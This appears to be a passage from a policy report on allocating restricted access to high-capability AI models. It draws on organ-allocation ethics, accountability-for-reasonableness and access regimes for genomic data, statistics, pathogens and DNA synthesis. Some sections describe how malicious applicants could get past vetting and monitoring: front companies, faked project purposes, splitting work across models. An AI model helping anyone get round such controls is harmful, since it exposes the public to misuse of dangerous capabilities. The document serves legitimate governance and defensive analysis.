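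In practice, first come, first served rewards people who hear about a treatment early and have time to queue, even though it looks neutral. Among the four applicants, it would probably favour the bank, whose staff follow AI announcements. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and it is quick and hard to corrupt. But it ignores how much each recipient would benefit, so Persad and colleagues would use it mainly to choose between roughly equal candidates.

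Their own proposal combines five principles: priority for the young, the patient's likely benefit, the number of lives saved, a lottery, and, in public health emergencies, usefulness in saving others. Organisations have no obvious equivalent of age, but the other four principles can apply to AI access.

### Where the comparison fails

Access to a restricted AI model differs from a donated organ because recipients could use the model to harm others, and the developer withholds it from some people for that reason. Refusing a suspected criminal access to the model doesn't free up access for a hospital, whereas a heart refused to one patient can go to another. The developer therefore has to decide who is safe enough to have access before it ranks applicants, and it shouldn't make that decision by lottery.

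A developer can also create a shortage without good reason. Toh and Jain warn against using worries about frontier systems to justify restricting systems that pose little risk. If a model is harmless and there is enough computing power to run it, developers don't need to ration access to it.

Writers disagree about how scarce access is. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on US export controls, says serving one more user or request costs almost nothing. Leicht calls access to a frontier model zero-sum, because running one takes so much computing power. He reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for capacity at other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Both can be right, because answering a single question costs little but searching millions of lines of code costs a great deal. Anthropic committed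 up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, or about $2 million for each of its first 50 or so organisations.

Risk can also make access scarce. Each additional user adds a login that someone could steal, so a developer may cap the number of users even when it trusts them all. The medical principles are then relevant again, because admitting the bank takes a place that the hospital could have had.

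Unlike a kidney, the benefits of a model can be divided, which makes the problem easier. A developer can give the hospital a finished repair without giving it the model, so some applicants who are denied direct access could still get most of what they need.

### One place, four applicants

The table shows how five principles would rank the four applicants.

| Principle | Likely winner | Main difficulty |
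| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest need | The hospital or the agency | The neediest applicant may be the least able to use the model |
| Most people protected | The volunteer | The numbers are hard to estimate |
| Equal chances | Whoever wins the draw | A draw ignores how much good each applicant could do |
| Past contribution | The volunteer | Past work may have little to do with future benefit |
| Ability to pay | The bank | It shuts out organisations that serve poor people |

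Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first, the medical version of allocating by need, because it ignores how much a patient will benefit and passes over people who will be just as ill later. Similarly, a hospital with nobody to install repairs would gain little from a list of its own flaws, however exposed it is. Need, though it seems the most humane principle, is more useful as a reason to favour applicants with few alternatives. The bank can hire consultants, but the agency may have no budget for them.

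The developer has to estimate how much access would reduce each applicant's risk of a serious breach to compare how many people it would protect. Suppose the bank has 10 million customers, and access would lower its chance of a breach this year by 0.1 percentage points. That would protect 10,000 people on average. The hospital has 50,000 patients, and access would lower its chance by 5 points, which would protect 2,500. The bank would protect more people, but if losing medical care is five times as bad as losing money from an account, the hospital's figure is equivalent to 12,500. The volunteer's library might run in systems that serve 100 million people, in which case even a reduction of 0.1 points would protect 100,000.

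Project Glasswing's criterion is the damage an attack could do to everyone at risk. This would overstate the bank's claim to access if the bank's own team would have found most of the flaws anyway.

The volunteer also has the best record of past contribution, since she has worked for years without pay. But Persad and colleagues would reward past contributions only from irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses, and they think former organ donors may qualify. Her work is generous but hardly comparable to donating an organ. She has a better argument about the future, because protecting her library protects everyone who runs it. Persad and colleagues call this instrumental value and accept it only in some emergencies, partly because people disagree about who is useful and can abuse the category.

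Ability to pay isn't considered a plausible way to allocate life-saving treatment. It is less objectionable for security tools, since fees help pay for the computers that run the model. But the highest bidder is often the applicant with the most alternatives. A developer could charge a bank the full price and give a hospital free credits, so that fees cover costs without determining who gets access.

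As in medicine, no single principle seems adequate here. The principles together favour the volunteer, provided that somebody helps her check and publish the repairs. The hospital and the agency would come next, with a lottery to decide between them if their claims were about equal. The bank would come last unless other banks depended on its systems to make payments. Someone who gave more weight to financial losses could reasonably put the bank higher.

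### What happened when large firms went first

In April 2026, Anthropic chose launch partners for Glasswing that included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, but no hospitals. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large US organisations that had early access, including Anthropic, with mostly Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's rules barred.

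The organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the barred firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share may have fallen only because the organisations disclosed more flaws. The study is therefore better evidence that access helped these organisations find flaws than that it prevented attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

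Some of the benefit may have reached organisations outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws in other companies' software, did not get access to Mythos. After the programme began, those who had previously searched only the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, but roughly 2.5 times as many in software from other companies. Giving Mythos to large firms seems to have led human researchers to examine software that had not been checked with the model. This helps the hospital if it buys that software, but researchers are much less likely to examine an appointment system that only one hospital uses.

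### Getting a place and being able to use it

Small organisations can be given access and still be unable to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power. Nine published explicit rules on who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether recipients used it.

She also followed her own award, a 25-seat workspace at a US university. The university required its technology department to review even free AI tools, so she asked for approval and received a ticket number. Eighteen days later she had no substantive answer. One request over a short period can't show how common such delays are, but it does illustrate her argument that equal awards can give unequal access, because some institutions have staff who routinely approve new tools and others have nobody assigned to the job.

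If the developer ranked applicants by how well they could use the model, it would keep favouring organisations that already have staff who can use it well. The developer could instead offer the hospital help with setup, or give the place to a security company that works for several hospitals. Lavinda suggests that programmes record how many awards lead to any use.

### Countries outside the US programmes

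The agency in the poorer country has the same problems as the hospital, and its citizens also have no say in the US decisions that affect it. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, argues that Africa can neither build frontier models nor obtain the most capable ones. He found no African government, operator or university among Glasswing's named members, but Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. He also dates the programme to autumn 2025, about half a year too early.

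Gorsky is more convincing on the indirect effects of exclusion. He cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Anthropic's rules bar Huawei from using its models, so an African telephone company with Huawei equipment depends on a supplier that can't use Mythos to check that equipment. The equipment hasn't necessarily become less safe, since Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own vulnerabilities after the launch. But firms with access improved much faster.

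Some countries base their claim to access on what they have contributed. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) reports a speech by Amitabh Kant, former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, who said India supplies nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine language models. The article gives no source for the figure. In its April editorial *Mythos challenge*, The Indian Express argued that India's data and many users entitle it to a seat in global AI governance, and asked whether a single company should decide who gets early access. Contributing data is a good reason to give India a voice in the rules or a fair price, but a weaker reason to put an Indian agency ahead of a hospital elsewhere, since people who use a chatbot have not made the kind of sacrifice that an organ donor has.

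Price also affects access. At the same summit, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the ordinary ChatGPT subscription of about $20 a month was expensive for many Kenyans and asked for prices that reflect local incomes. Leicht suggests that US allies could offer cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access, but this also depends on a country's means. Ethiopia's whole electricity system can generate about 9,500 megawatts, according to Gorsky, less than the 10,000 planned for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

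The Cairo Review sets out three arguments from political philosophy against one country restricting AI alone:

- Trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. A software company in Nairobi is at a disadvantage if its American rival can find flaws with Mythos and it can't.
- People who are subject to coercion are owed a justification they could accept. A foreign user whose access ends overnight has usually received none.
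- Countries whose economies depend on each other should share essential resources fairly, and AI may be becoming one of them.

Defenders of the restrictions reply that an adversary could use the same models for weapons and cyberattacks, and that a US lead leaves time to develop AI safely. The essay argues that claims of justice may be strict demands that a government can't simply weigh against its security, and that the restrictions may not work.

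Security is a strong reason to deny the model to a hostile state's intelligence agency. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to run the model on the benefits agency's behalf and send it the patches. The benefits agency may have no right to use Mythos itself, but it has a good claim to protection. If an American company finds a flaw in software that the agency also runs, the agency should get the patch as soon as an American bank does.

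Some argue that access isn't the main obstacle for poorer countries. Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, compare an engineer in London who can test a new version of her work every thirty minutes with one in Lagos who may wait days. Access to a model would not give the Lagos engineer the computers and data she lacks. Gorsky agrees that Africa is short of skills and power, but says these take years to build, while attackers may have comparable models within months. He therefore recommends agreements to share threat information, which can start sooner.

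### Accountability for reasonableness

People can accept all these considerations and still rank the four applicants differently. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin found the same disagreement in health care. Their work began in the early 1990s, when they studied how US health organisations set priorities and limits (Sabin, *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania*, 2007). Daniels argues in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

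A fair process is meant to produce a legitimate decision, which is not necessarily the right one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial that ends in a not-guilty verdict. Someone may think the verdict is wrong and still accept the court's authority to reach it. Similarly, the hospital might accept losing to the volunteer without agreeing that she should have won.

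The framework has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains in detail:

1. Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
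3. Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in response to their arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

The developer would be giving the hospital a relevant reason if it said that the volunteer's library protects more people, including the hospital's own patients, but not if it said that the bank is a bigger customer.

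Critics object that it is hard to tell which reasons are relevant. *Who decides who goes first?* (Battisti and Mannelli, 2025) proposes that a reason must at least be general and impartial, follow logically from stated assumptions, and fit the evidence. Giving priority to the greatest need and protecting the most people would both meet this standard, so the framework can't determine whether the hospital or the volunteer should get access. It can only exclude bad reasons and give the loser a chance to respond.

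### Three deciders compared

The table applies the four conditions to company selection and US government selection as they worked in 2026. No independent body chooses users yet, so the last column shows what such a body would need.

| Condition | Company | US government | Independent body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicity | Partly met: some requirements are public, but reasons for individual decisions are not | Mostly unmet: the executive order is public, but the framework and partner lists are not | A duty to publish criteria and reasons |
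| Relevance | Partly met: security and public benefit are relevant, but OpenAI's biology terms also let it end access to protect its business | Unclear: protecting infrastructure is relevant, but outsiders can't see why officials approve anyone | Criteria that affected groups have helped to set |
| Appeal and revision | Unmet: Anthropic lets applicants try again, but nobody outside the company reviews a refusal | Unmet: the order gives a rejected organisation no right it could enforce in court | A separate panel for appeals |
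| Enforcement | Unmet: a company can rewrite its own rules | Unmet: no published rule commits officials to a fair process | A law or contract that binds developers |

Companies do slightly better than the government at making their rules public, although a government usually has the stronger claim to make rules for everyone. Ponomarenko and Friedman argue in *Democratic Accountability and Policing* that democratic accountability requires transparent rules before officials act. The US government did not meet that requirement in June, when it cleared customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework for doing so existed, as Roytburg and Nolan reported.

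Companies should in fairness be compared with independent bodies as they work in practice. Researchers have applied the same four conditions to public bodies in health care, with mixed results. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examines the Israeli committee that recommends which treatments the public system should cover. In 2019, as in 1999, no statute required the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, and the rules on appeals met the enforcement condition only in part. Yet the study found stable public support for the committee, which it attributes to the members' professionalism and the committee's transparency in practice. A body that decided who could use AI models might also earn trust without fully meeting every condition.

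### Knowledge, mandate and impartiality

Developers have the best technical case for deciding who gets access. They know what their models can do, see how people use them and can quickly close an account. Battisti and Mannelli consider a similar argument that doctors should ration treatment because they know their patients best. Battisti and Mannelli reply that this knowledge helps a doctor apply criteria but gives her no special authority to set them. If each doctor followed her own values, similar patients would get different treatment. The hospital already faces that problem when it applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also sell to the applicants they judge, so they have an interest in the outcome.

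Battisti and Mannelli would give the final decision to elected politicians or people whom politicians appoint, with experts advising but not voting. They suggest, for example, three representatives from the governing majority and two from the opposition. A panel of experts could set the criteria more carefully, but Battisti and Mannelli argue that experts have no method for settling disagreements about values, as scientists have for disagreements about facts. They add that governments already make the same kind of value judgement when they divide money between health and education.

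This argument gives the US government a better claim than Anthropic to decide whether an American hospital should come before an American bank. The claim weakens when officials keep their criteria secret, because voters then can't judge those criteria. It is weaker still for applicants abroad. The democratic argument is that people should have a part in collective decisions that affect them, but the citizens the benefits agency serves can't vote in US elections.

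Public scrutiny can also make decisions worse. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue that poorly informed citizens may reward officials for bad decisions. If officials approved an attacker's access to Mythos, it would make headlines, but if they refused thousands of clinics, it would go unnoticed. Officials who wanted to look careful would then have reason to refuse too many applicants.

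An independent body would be under less pressure of this kind because it would have no sales to protect and no election to win. It could therefore treat a developer's competitor or a foreign agency more impartially. But it would rely on developers for information about the models, and whoever appointed its members could influence them. Its experts might also have different priorities from the public. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a study of a programme to manage waiting times in Ontario, found that the public had no part in its decisions, so nobody could know whether people would have accepted the experts' reasons. Another option is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question and make recommendations. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* considers whether such assemblies could make health decisions more legitimate.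 An assembly could debate whether hospitals should get access before banks, but it would struggle to find out whether an applicant was a front for a criminal group.

These strengths suit different tasks. Accountable public officials have the best claim to set priorities, developers are well placed to check applicants against those priorities, and an independent body is best placed to hear appeals. The hospital could then accept the developer's technical judgement of its security without having to accept the developer's view of how much hospitals matter.

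### Should the criteria be public?

Each of these arrangements depends on publishing criteria, which malicious applicants could use to work out what to fake. Experience in medicine shows that this worry is reasonable. Persad and colleagues report that under the US organ allocation system, wealthy patients joined several waiting lists at once, and some transplant centres misrepresented their patients' health to get them organs sooner.

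Yet they don't recommend secrecy. They prefer criteria that are hard to manipulate, such as age, which an identity document can prove. They also think people who hide their principles to avoid complaints may lose legitimacy. For AI models, a statement of good intentions is easy to fake, but confirmation from the owner of the system under test is harder to fake. If a criterion stops working once applicants know about it, it was probably a poor test of trustworthiness.

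Secrecy also harms honest applicants more than determined attackers. A state intelligence agency could set up several companies, apply through each and learn from the refusals, whereas the hospital would probably apply once and give up. At least some programmes can clearly publish their rules, since nine of the ten that Lavinda studied stated who was eligible, though most of them offer ordinary credits or subscriptions, where a mistake would do less harm.

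Whether to publish the criteria depends on how dangerous the capability is. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious, suppose that publishing the criteria lets in five more malicious applicants. Suppose it also cuts wrongful refusals from 5% to 4%, because honest applicants now know what to submit, and so admits 999 more of them. If each of those 999 gains $10,000, publishing does more good than harm as long as the five malicious users do less than about $2 million of harm each, on average. That might be true for a tool that checks reported flaws, but it would be much harder to believe for one that could help somebody design a virus.

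Even then, the developer can publish what applicants must prove and how it ranks them, and conceal only the signs it uses to detect forged documents. The harder case is an applicant whom an intelligence agency suspects for reasons it can't reveal. The agency could show its evidence to a reviewer with security clearance who works for neither the agency nor the developer. The applicant would still not learn the full reason, but someone without a stake in the refusal would have checked it.

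## What can older systems of controlled access teach?

Geneticists, statisticians and microbiologists decided who could use sensitive or dangerous material long before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Trusted access programmes for AI are less than a year old, so there is little evidence of how often they admit the wrong people. The older systems have years of figures on approvals, delays and breaches, although some of those figures overstate how well the systems work.

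### Committees for genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of genetic and health data from research volunteers. A leak could expose private facts about them. Each dataset also comes with limits on its use. For example, the volunteers in one study may have agreed to let their data be used only for diabetes research.

Suppose a professor wants one of these datasets. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, she must be a permanent employee of her university, at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students can't apply, though they can work on her project. She describes her research, and an official authorized to sign for the university approves the request. A data access committee then checks whether her plan fits the limits on the dataset. If it does, she gets the data for a year, then must report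 on her progress and either renew or close the project.

If the committee rejects her request, it tells her why, and she can revise and resubmit it. Common reasons are a plan that doesn't match the dataset's limits, an inadequate letter of ethics approval, and naming the wrong person as the signing official. The instructions mention no appeal to anyone else. A hospital that Anthropic turned down can also reapply, but it would have a better chance if it knew what was wrong with its first application.

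Getting access to controlled genomic data is slow. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a 2014 survey in which 80 respondents had used dbGaP. Thirty said their first application took less than three months, and another 30 said three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, an account from the University of California, Santa Cruz, gives two to three months as typical for controlled datasets in general. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's Finance Ministry. Part of the delay came from the university itself, where lawyers and others had to review each contract.

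Committees also work in different ways. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 11% of committees let a single member process a request, while 37% required the full committee. Some 41% needed a unanimous decision and another 41% a majority, so the same request could pass at one committee and fail at another. About 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month, yet 71% of members said their job description did not explicitly include the work.

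Recorded breaches are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports that by July 2018 the agency had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%. Some violations were caused by software errors or by the scientists who supplied the data, rather than by approved users. After one faulty submission, NIH had 64 approved users destroy their copies (NIH, 2018).

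But the figure includes only violations that somebody noticed. Users promise to report a violation within 24 hours, but a user who is secretly selling the data will not report it.

A breach at UK Biobank, a separate British archive, shows how much such a figure could miss. In April 2026, data on its volunteers appeared for sale on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, and at least one listing seemed to cover all 500,000 of them. The UK science minister told Parliament that the data came from three research institutions with legitimate access, according to The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba*. The institutions had been allowed to download the data, and nobody had broken in to get it. The breach came to light when the listings appeared.

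UK Biobank revoked the three institutions' access and closed its research platform to everyone. That locked out more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. By June it was also trying to recall copies that legitimate researchers had downloaded, as Moran reported in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (2026). Before reopening, it planned to have staff check files that researchers wanted to take out.

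Structured access avoids part of this problem because the hospital never holds a copy of Mythos, only the exploits the model has written for it. The closure, like the withdrawal of Fable in June, shut out people who had done nothing wrong.

### Approving a person once

A committee that reviews every project can't easily keep up with demand. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genomic data, therefore supports three tiers of access. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* describes them. Anyone can use open data, while committees like those at NIH decide who can use controlled data. Registered access, the middle tier, is granted based on a researcher's role instead of a review of each project.

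*Registered access* divides the process into three steps. In authentication, the researcher proves who she is. In attestation, she shows that she meets the requirements for the data and agrees to the terms of use. In authorization, the system permits her to see particular data or do particular things with it.

A Library Card is a credential for researchers. According to *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*, a researcher's home institution can confirm her affiliation, or an established researcher might vouch for her. Vouching would help an independent security researcher who looks for flaws in open-source libraries, since she has no employer to confirm what she does. A card that several AI companies accepted would also spare a hospital from proving the same facts to Anthropic and OpenAI separately. But a card that was stolen or issued to the wrong person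 would give access to several models at once.

### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies hold confidential records, such as tax and health data, that researchers can use to study whole populations. Many agencies use the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) promoted, to decide who may access these records. It divides the decision into five questions, set out on the Five Safes website. The last column of the table adapts each question to an AI model.

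| Dimension | Question about data | Question about an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe projects | Is the proposed use lawful, ethical and sensible? | Is the work lawful, and does its benefit justify using a dangerous capability? |
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | Can everyone with a login be trusted, and can they handle what the model produces? |
| Safe data | Could the data reveal confidential information about somebody? | How much harm could this version of the model do, and would a weaker one be enough? |
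| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent misuse and mistakes? | Does the service keep out strangers, record what users do and contain errors? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal confidential information? | Could an answer hurt anyone if it spread, and who checks it first? |

For the hospital, the project is a test of its own appointment system, and the people are the named engineers who will run it. The "safe data" question becomes which model they use, in this case Mythos with exploit development switched on but the biology safeguards left in place. The setting could be a monitored account and a copy of the appointment system with no patient records in it. The engineers can take the patch out of that setting, but they should leave the exploit there.

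An agency judges the five questions together, so strictness on one can make up for leniency on another. A file meant for the public has to be safe in itself, because the agency won't know who downloads it. More detailed records should be available only to trusted people in a secure setting. Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos on much the same principle.

"Safe outputs" is the hardest question to apply to AI. Before a table of average incomes leaves a secure environment, staff can check whether it reveals anyone's salary. Nobody could read every answer Mythos gives, so an AI company has to rely mostly on automatic filters.

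### Fast decisions and slow access

The British system applies the framework on a large scale. It has accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 secure environments and nearly 1,300 projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new criteria. Under the proposed criteria, researchers would need either a degree with training in analysis or research methods, or two years of applied research experience. They would also have to take a course on handling data safely and agree to appear on a public register.

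The UK Statistics Authority also proposes to limit access to people physically in the UK. The US directive of June 2026 used citizenship instead. Location is easier to check. Users can disguise it, however, and the draft would require secure environments to monitor for such attempts.

Each project needs its own approval. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) lists five tests: public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, privacy protection and a completed ethical review. The panel's independent members include academics and a statistician from industry. Its terms require it to publish a summary of the applications it rejects, with reasons. Later applicants could learn from these summaries what the panel considers inadequate.

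A rejected applicant has 28 working days to appeal, but only on the grounds that the panel broke its own procedures or that something else went materially wrong with the assessment. She can't appeal just because she thinks the panel misjudged the public benefit. The panel's chair also sits on the group that hears the appeal, so even this system doesn't provide a fully independent review.

In 2021 the panel cut the wait for a decision from between six and eight weeks to four days, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Successes of the Research Accreditation Panel 2021*. Officials began to approve projects that clearly met the criteria, and members reviewed the others online instead of waiting for a monthly meeting. An AI company could sort its applications in the same way and save its reviewers' time for the difficult ones.

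But approval is only one stage. In the year to September 2026, researchers at the ONS waited a median of 17 working days after approval before their data was available, and a mean of 33, so a minority waited far longer. In a survey that Welpton (2025) presented, many researchers believed that getting data through secure environments took more than 12 months. This was their perception, not a measured wait, but people who expect such a delay may never apply. Respondents often didn't understand the stages or how long each should take, and Welpton recommends publishing that information. Anthropic's two-week target for its middle tier covers only its own review, and the hospital would also have to collect certificates and get its own managers to agree.

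*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) makes a more basic criticism of the Five Safes, which is that checking a project assumes the person describing it is honest. A malicious user can describe a safe project, get the data and use it for something else, and banning her later doesn't undo the harm. An honest team can also end up doing work outside the project it described. A company without access might persuade the researchers to run an analysis for it, much as a client might ask an approved security firm to put a question to Mythos. Anthropic's separate approval for managed services deals with part of that risk.

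### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that hold organisms and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory's application lists its facilities, the agents it wants, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors then visit the site to verify these details before the laboratory gets a certificate, whereas OpenAI's form for biology access doesn't mention a visit.

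Each person also needs approval. The laboratory has to identify her as having a legitimate need, according to *Security Risk Assessments*, and the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally disqualifies her. The programme's regulations allow anyone who is refused to appeal in writing to the responsible government department.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused only 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. It refused 17 in 2023 and 16 in 2022. Perhaps laboratories put forward only suitable people, or perhaps a records check misses dangerous people with clean records. The number of refusals doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same would be true if Anthropic announced that it had turned away 18 applicants.

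Unlike NIH, the programme keeps checking on people after approving them. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had access. That year it received no reports of theft, nine of loss, and 273 of releases, in which an agent exposed a worker or escaped its first layer of containment. None of the releases made anyone ill. Most of the reported incidents therefore seem to have been accidents among approved people. AI companies also have to consider accidents, because an honest hospital could leak an exploit through a badly configured server.

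The programme can take years to approve a new organisation. In 2024 it considered 15 applications from new organisations, 12 of them submitted in earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, though not necessarily because of the rules. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

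The government also publishes the list of agents it regulates. A terrorist could learn from it which organisms officials consider most dangerous, but a laboratory could hardly follow the rules without it. By contrast, the threshold for a covered AI model is classified.

### Companies that make DNA to order

Rules for laboratories are less useful if an attacker can make a pathogen instead of obtaining one. Scientists have already built several dangerous viruses from synthetic DNA, including the 1918 influenza strain, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Many companies that sell DNA therefore check both their customers and the sequences they order.

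These checks have long been voluntary in the United States. Federal guidance from 2010 recommended that companies verify each customer's identity and legitimacy, and ask further questions where necessary. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, noted in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) that the guidance had not changed and that nobody knew what share of commercial DNA was screened. The industry group whose members promise to screen estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. A customer refused by one of them can order from a company that doesn't screen, so she has no need to appeal.

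Even companies that screen orders can miss a dangerous one if they see only part of it. In one test, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments that together were enough to make the 1918 influenza virus, because none of them could know that others were supplying the rest. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress reports that it had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to its shared office without answering any questions. A short fragment can't infect anyone, but the supplier didn't know why the customer wanted it.

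As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of screening makes up a larger share of the price, so a company that skips screening can undercut its competitors. AI developers could face similar pressure if customers moved to whichever company checked them least.

The DNA synthesis industry's best idea for AI companies may be the undercover test. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes placing suspicious orders through the normal channels under the names of invented customers. The Institute for Progress wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests of this kind. An AI company could ask trusted outsiders to apply under the names of invented security firms. The results would give it some evidence of what share of malicious applicants its vetting catches, which the calculation for 100,000 applicants assumed to be 90%. The true share could be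 lower than the tests suggest, since a well-prepared spy might do better than the testers.

### Where the analogies fail

Many of the older systems depend on knowing what the user will do. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, argue that the project should be considered before the other four questions, because it determines whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy. A dataset on diabetes patients can answer only a limited range of questions. But a hospital approved to test its appointment system with Mythos could also use the model to help attack a competitor, so the approved project is a much weaker guide to how the hospital will use it.

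NIH can't watch what the professor does with data she has downloaded to her own computer, but Anthropic can compare the hospital's requests with the purpose the hospital declared. This makes registered access more promising for AI than it might seem, because a developer can approve a person for a broad role and then monitor what she does. But monitoring is weaker when privacy matters most. A drug company may not want Anthropic, which now develops drugs itself, to read its researchers' questions.

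Another difference is that AI models change quickly. Anthrax is about as dangerous now as it was in 2019, so the laboratory that waited five years for its certificate still got what it had asked for. Anthropic, however, released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. If the hospital had waited three or four months, as many dbGaP users did, its approval could have arrived after a newer version had replaced the one it applied for. An old approval can also become too permissive when an upgrade gives the same users a far more capable model, and yearly renewal, as at NIH, would be too infrequent to prevent this.

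NIH and the UK Statistics Authority are public bodies, and neither loses a sale when it refuses a researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI choose among paying customers, some of whom may compete with them. DNA synthesis is the closest match in this respect, since private companies also screen their own customers. It has the most worrying results of the four systems, but the comparison is a little unfair because people went looking for its failures, while the low figures for genomic data and pathogens count only reported incidents.

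Refusal works best when the applicant can't get the same thing elsewhere. If NIH refuses the professor a dataset, she usually has no other source for it. Someone Anthropic refuses may be able to download a comparable model within months. An attacker could also divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different company's model, as the testers did with the influenza virus. AI companies could catch some of this by warning one another about suspicious customers, but they wouldn't see any part the attacker ran on a personal computer.

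## What would a shared framework need to specify?

A shared framework for access would be a set of written rules that several developers and governments apply. A hospital seeking access could then send the same documents to Anthropic and OpenAI and get the same answer, or see why the answers differ. Each company could still judge its own applicants.

The framework would need eight parts. The Five Safes framework for data access covers purpose, people and safeguards, but not when a restriction ends or what a rejected applicant can do.

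| Part | Question | Main options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which capabilities does the framework restrict, and what triggers a restriction? | A fixed test score; a comparison with what anyone can already get |
| Expiry | When does a restriction end? | On a set date; after a review; when the developer chooses |
| Purpose | Which uses are legitimate, and how does an applicant show hers? | A list of permitted uses; a list of banned ones; approval of each project |
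| Eligibility | Which people and institutions may apply? | Organisations only; individuals whom somebody vouches for; limits by country |
| Safeguards | Which protections stay on at each tier? | Filters; isolated test systems; finished results without direct access |
| Oversight | Who watches how people use the model? | The developer; the user's institution; an outside auditor |
| Refusal and withdrawal | What reasons must the decision-maker give, and who hears an appeal? | A second reviewer in the company; an outside panel |
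| Public reporting | What can everyone see? | Criteria only; criteria and totals; individual decisions |

### When a restriction starts and ends

A shared framework should restrict particular abilities rather than whole models, because a developer can offer the same model in safer and more dangerous forms, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

The simplest trigger for restricting access is a fixed score. For example, a developer might have to restrict any cyber ability that reaches level 4, the skill of a human expert, on the UK AI Security Institute's scale. This rule is easy to understand, but it goes out of date. If a free model reached level 4 next year, a hospital would still have to ask permission to use a paid one.

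The alternative is to measure how much a model adds to what anyone can already download, so that restrictions lapse as open models catch up. But one reckless developer could then end a restriction for everyone by publishing a dangerous model, since competitors could release models with the same ability on the grounds that they add nothing. Releasing them would be a serious mistake in biology, where a second model that is easier to use could still put the ability within reach of more people.

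A framework could start a restriction when a model reaches a fixed score, then regularly compare the model with open ones to decide whether to continue the restriction. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber capability, so a review every six months seems about right. The restriction would end unless the developer could show that it still prevented a meaningful amount of harm. A user's approval should also expire when her project ends or when a much more capable model replaces the one she applied for.

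Toh and Jain also propose an upper limit, the Capability Boundary, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. Leaving out such a limit means assuming that good enough vetting can make any ability safe to supply.

### Purposes and applicants

Banned uses are probably the easiest part to agree on, because AI companies' rules already overlap. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company's safeguards for vetted defenders still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. Anthropic bars extortion and denial-of-service attacks. A list of permitted uses is harder to write, since it will always leave out some unforeseen legitimate work. Reviewing each project avoids this problem but takes time, so it suits only the most dangerous abilities.

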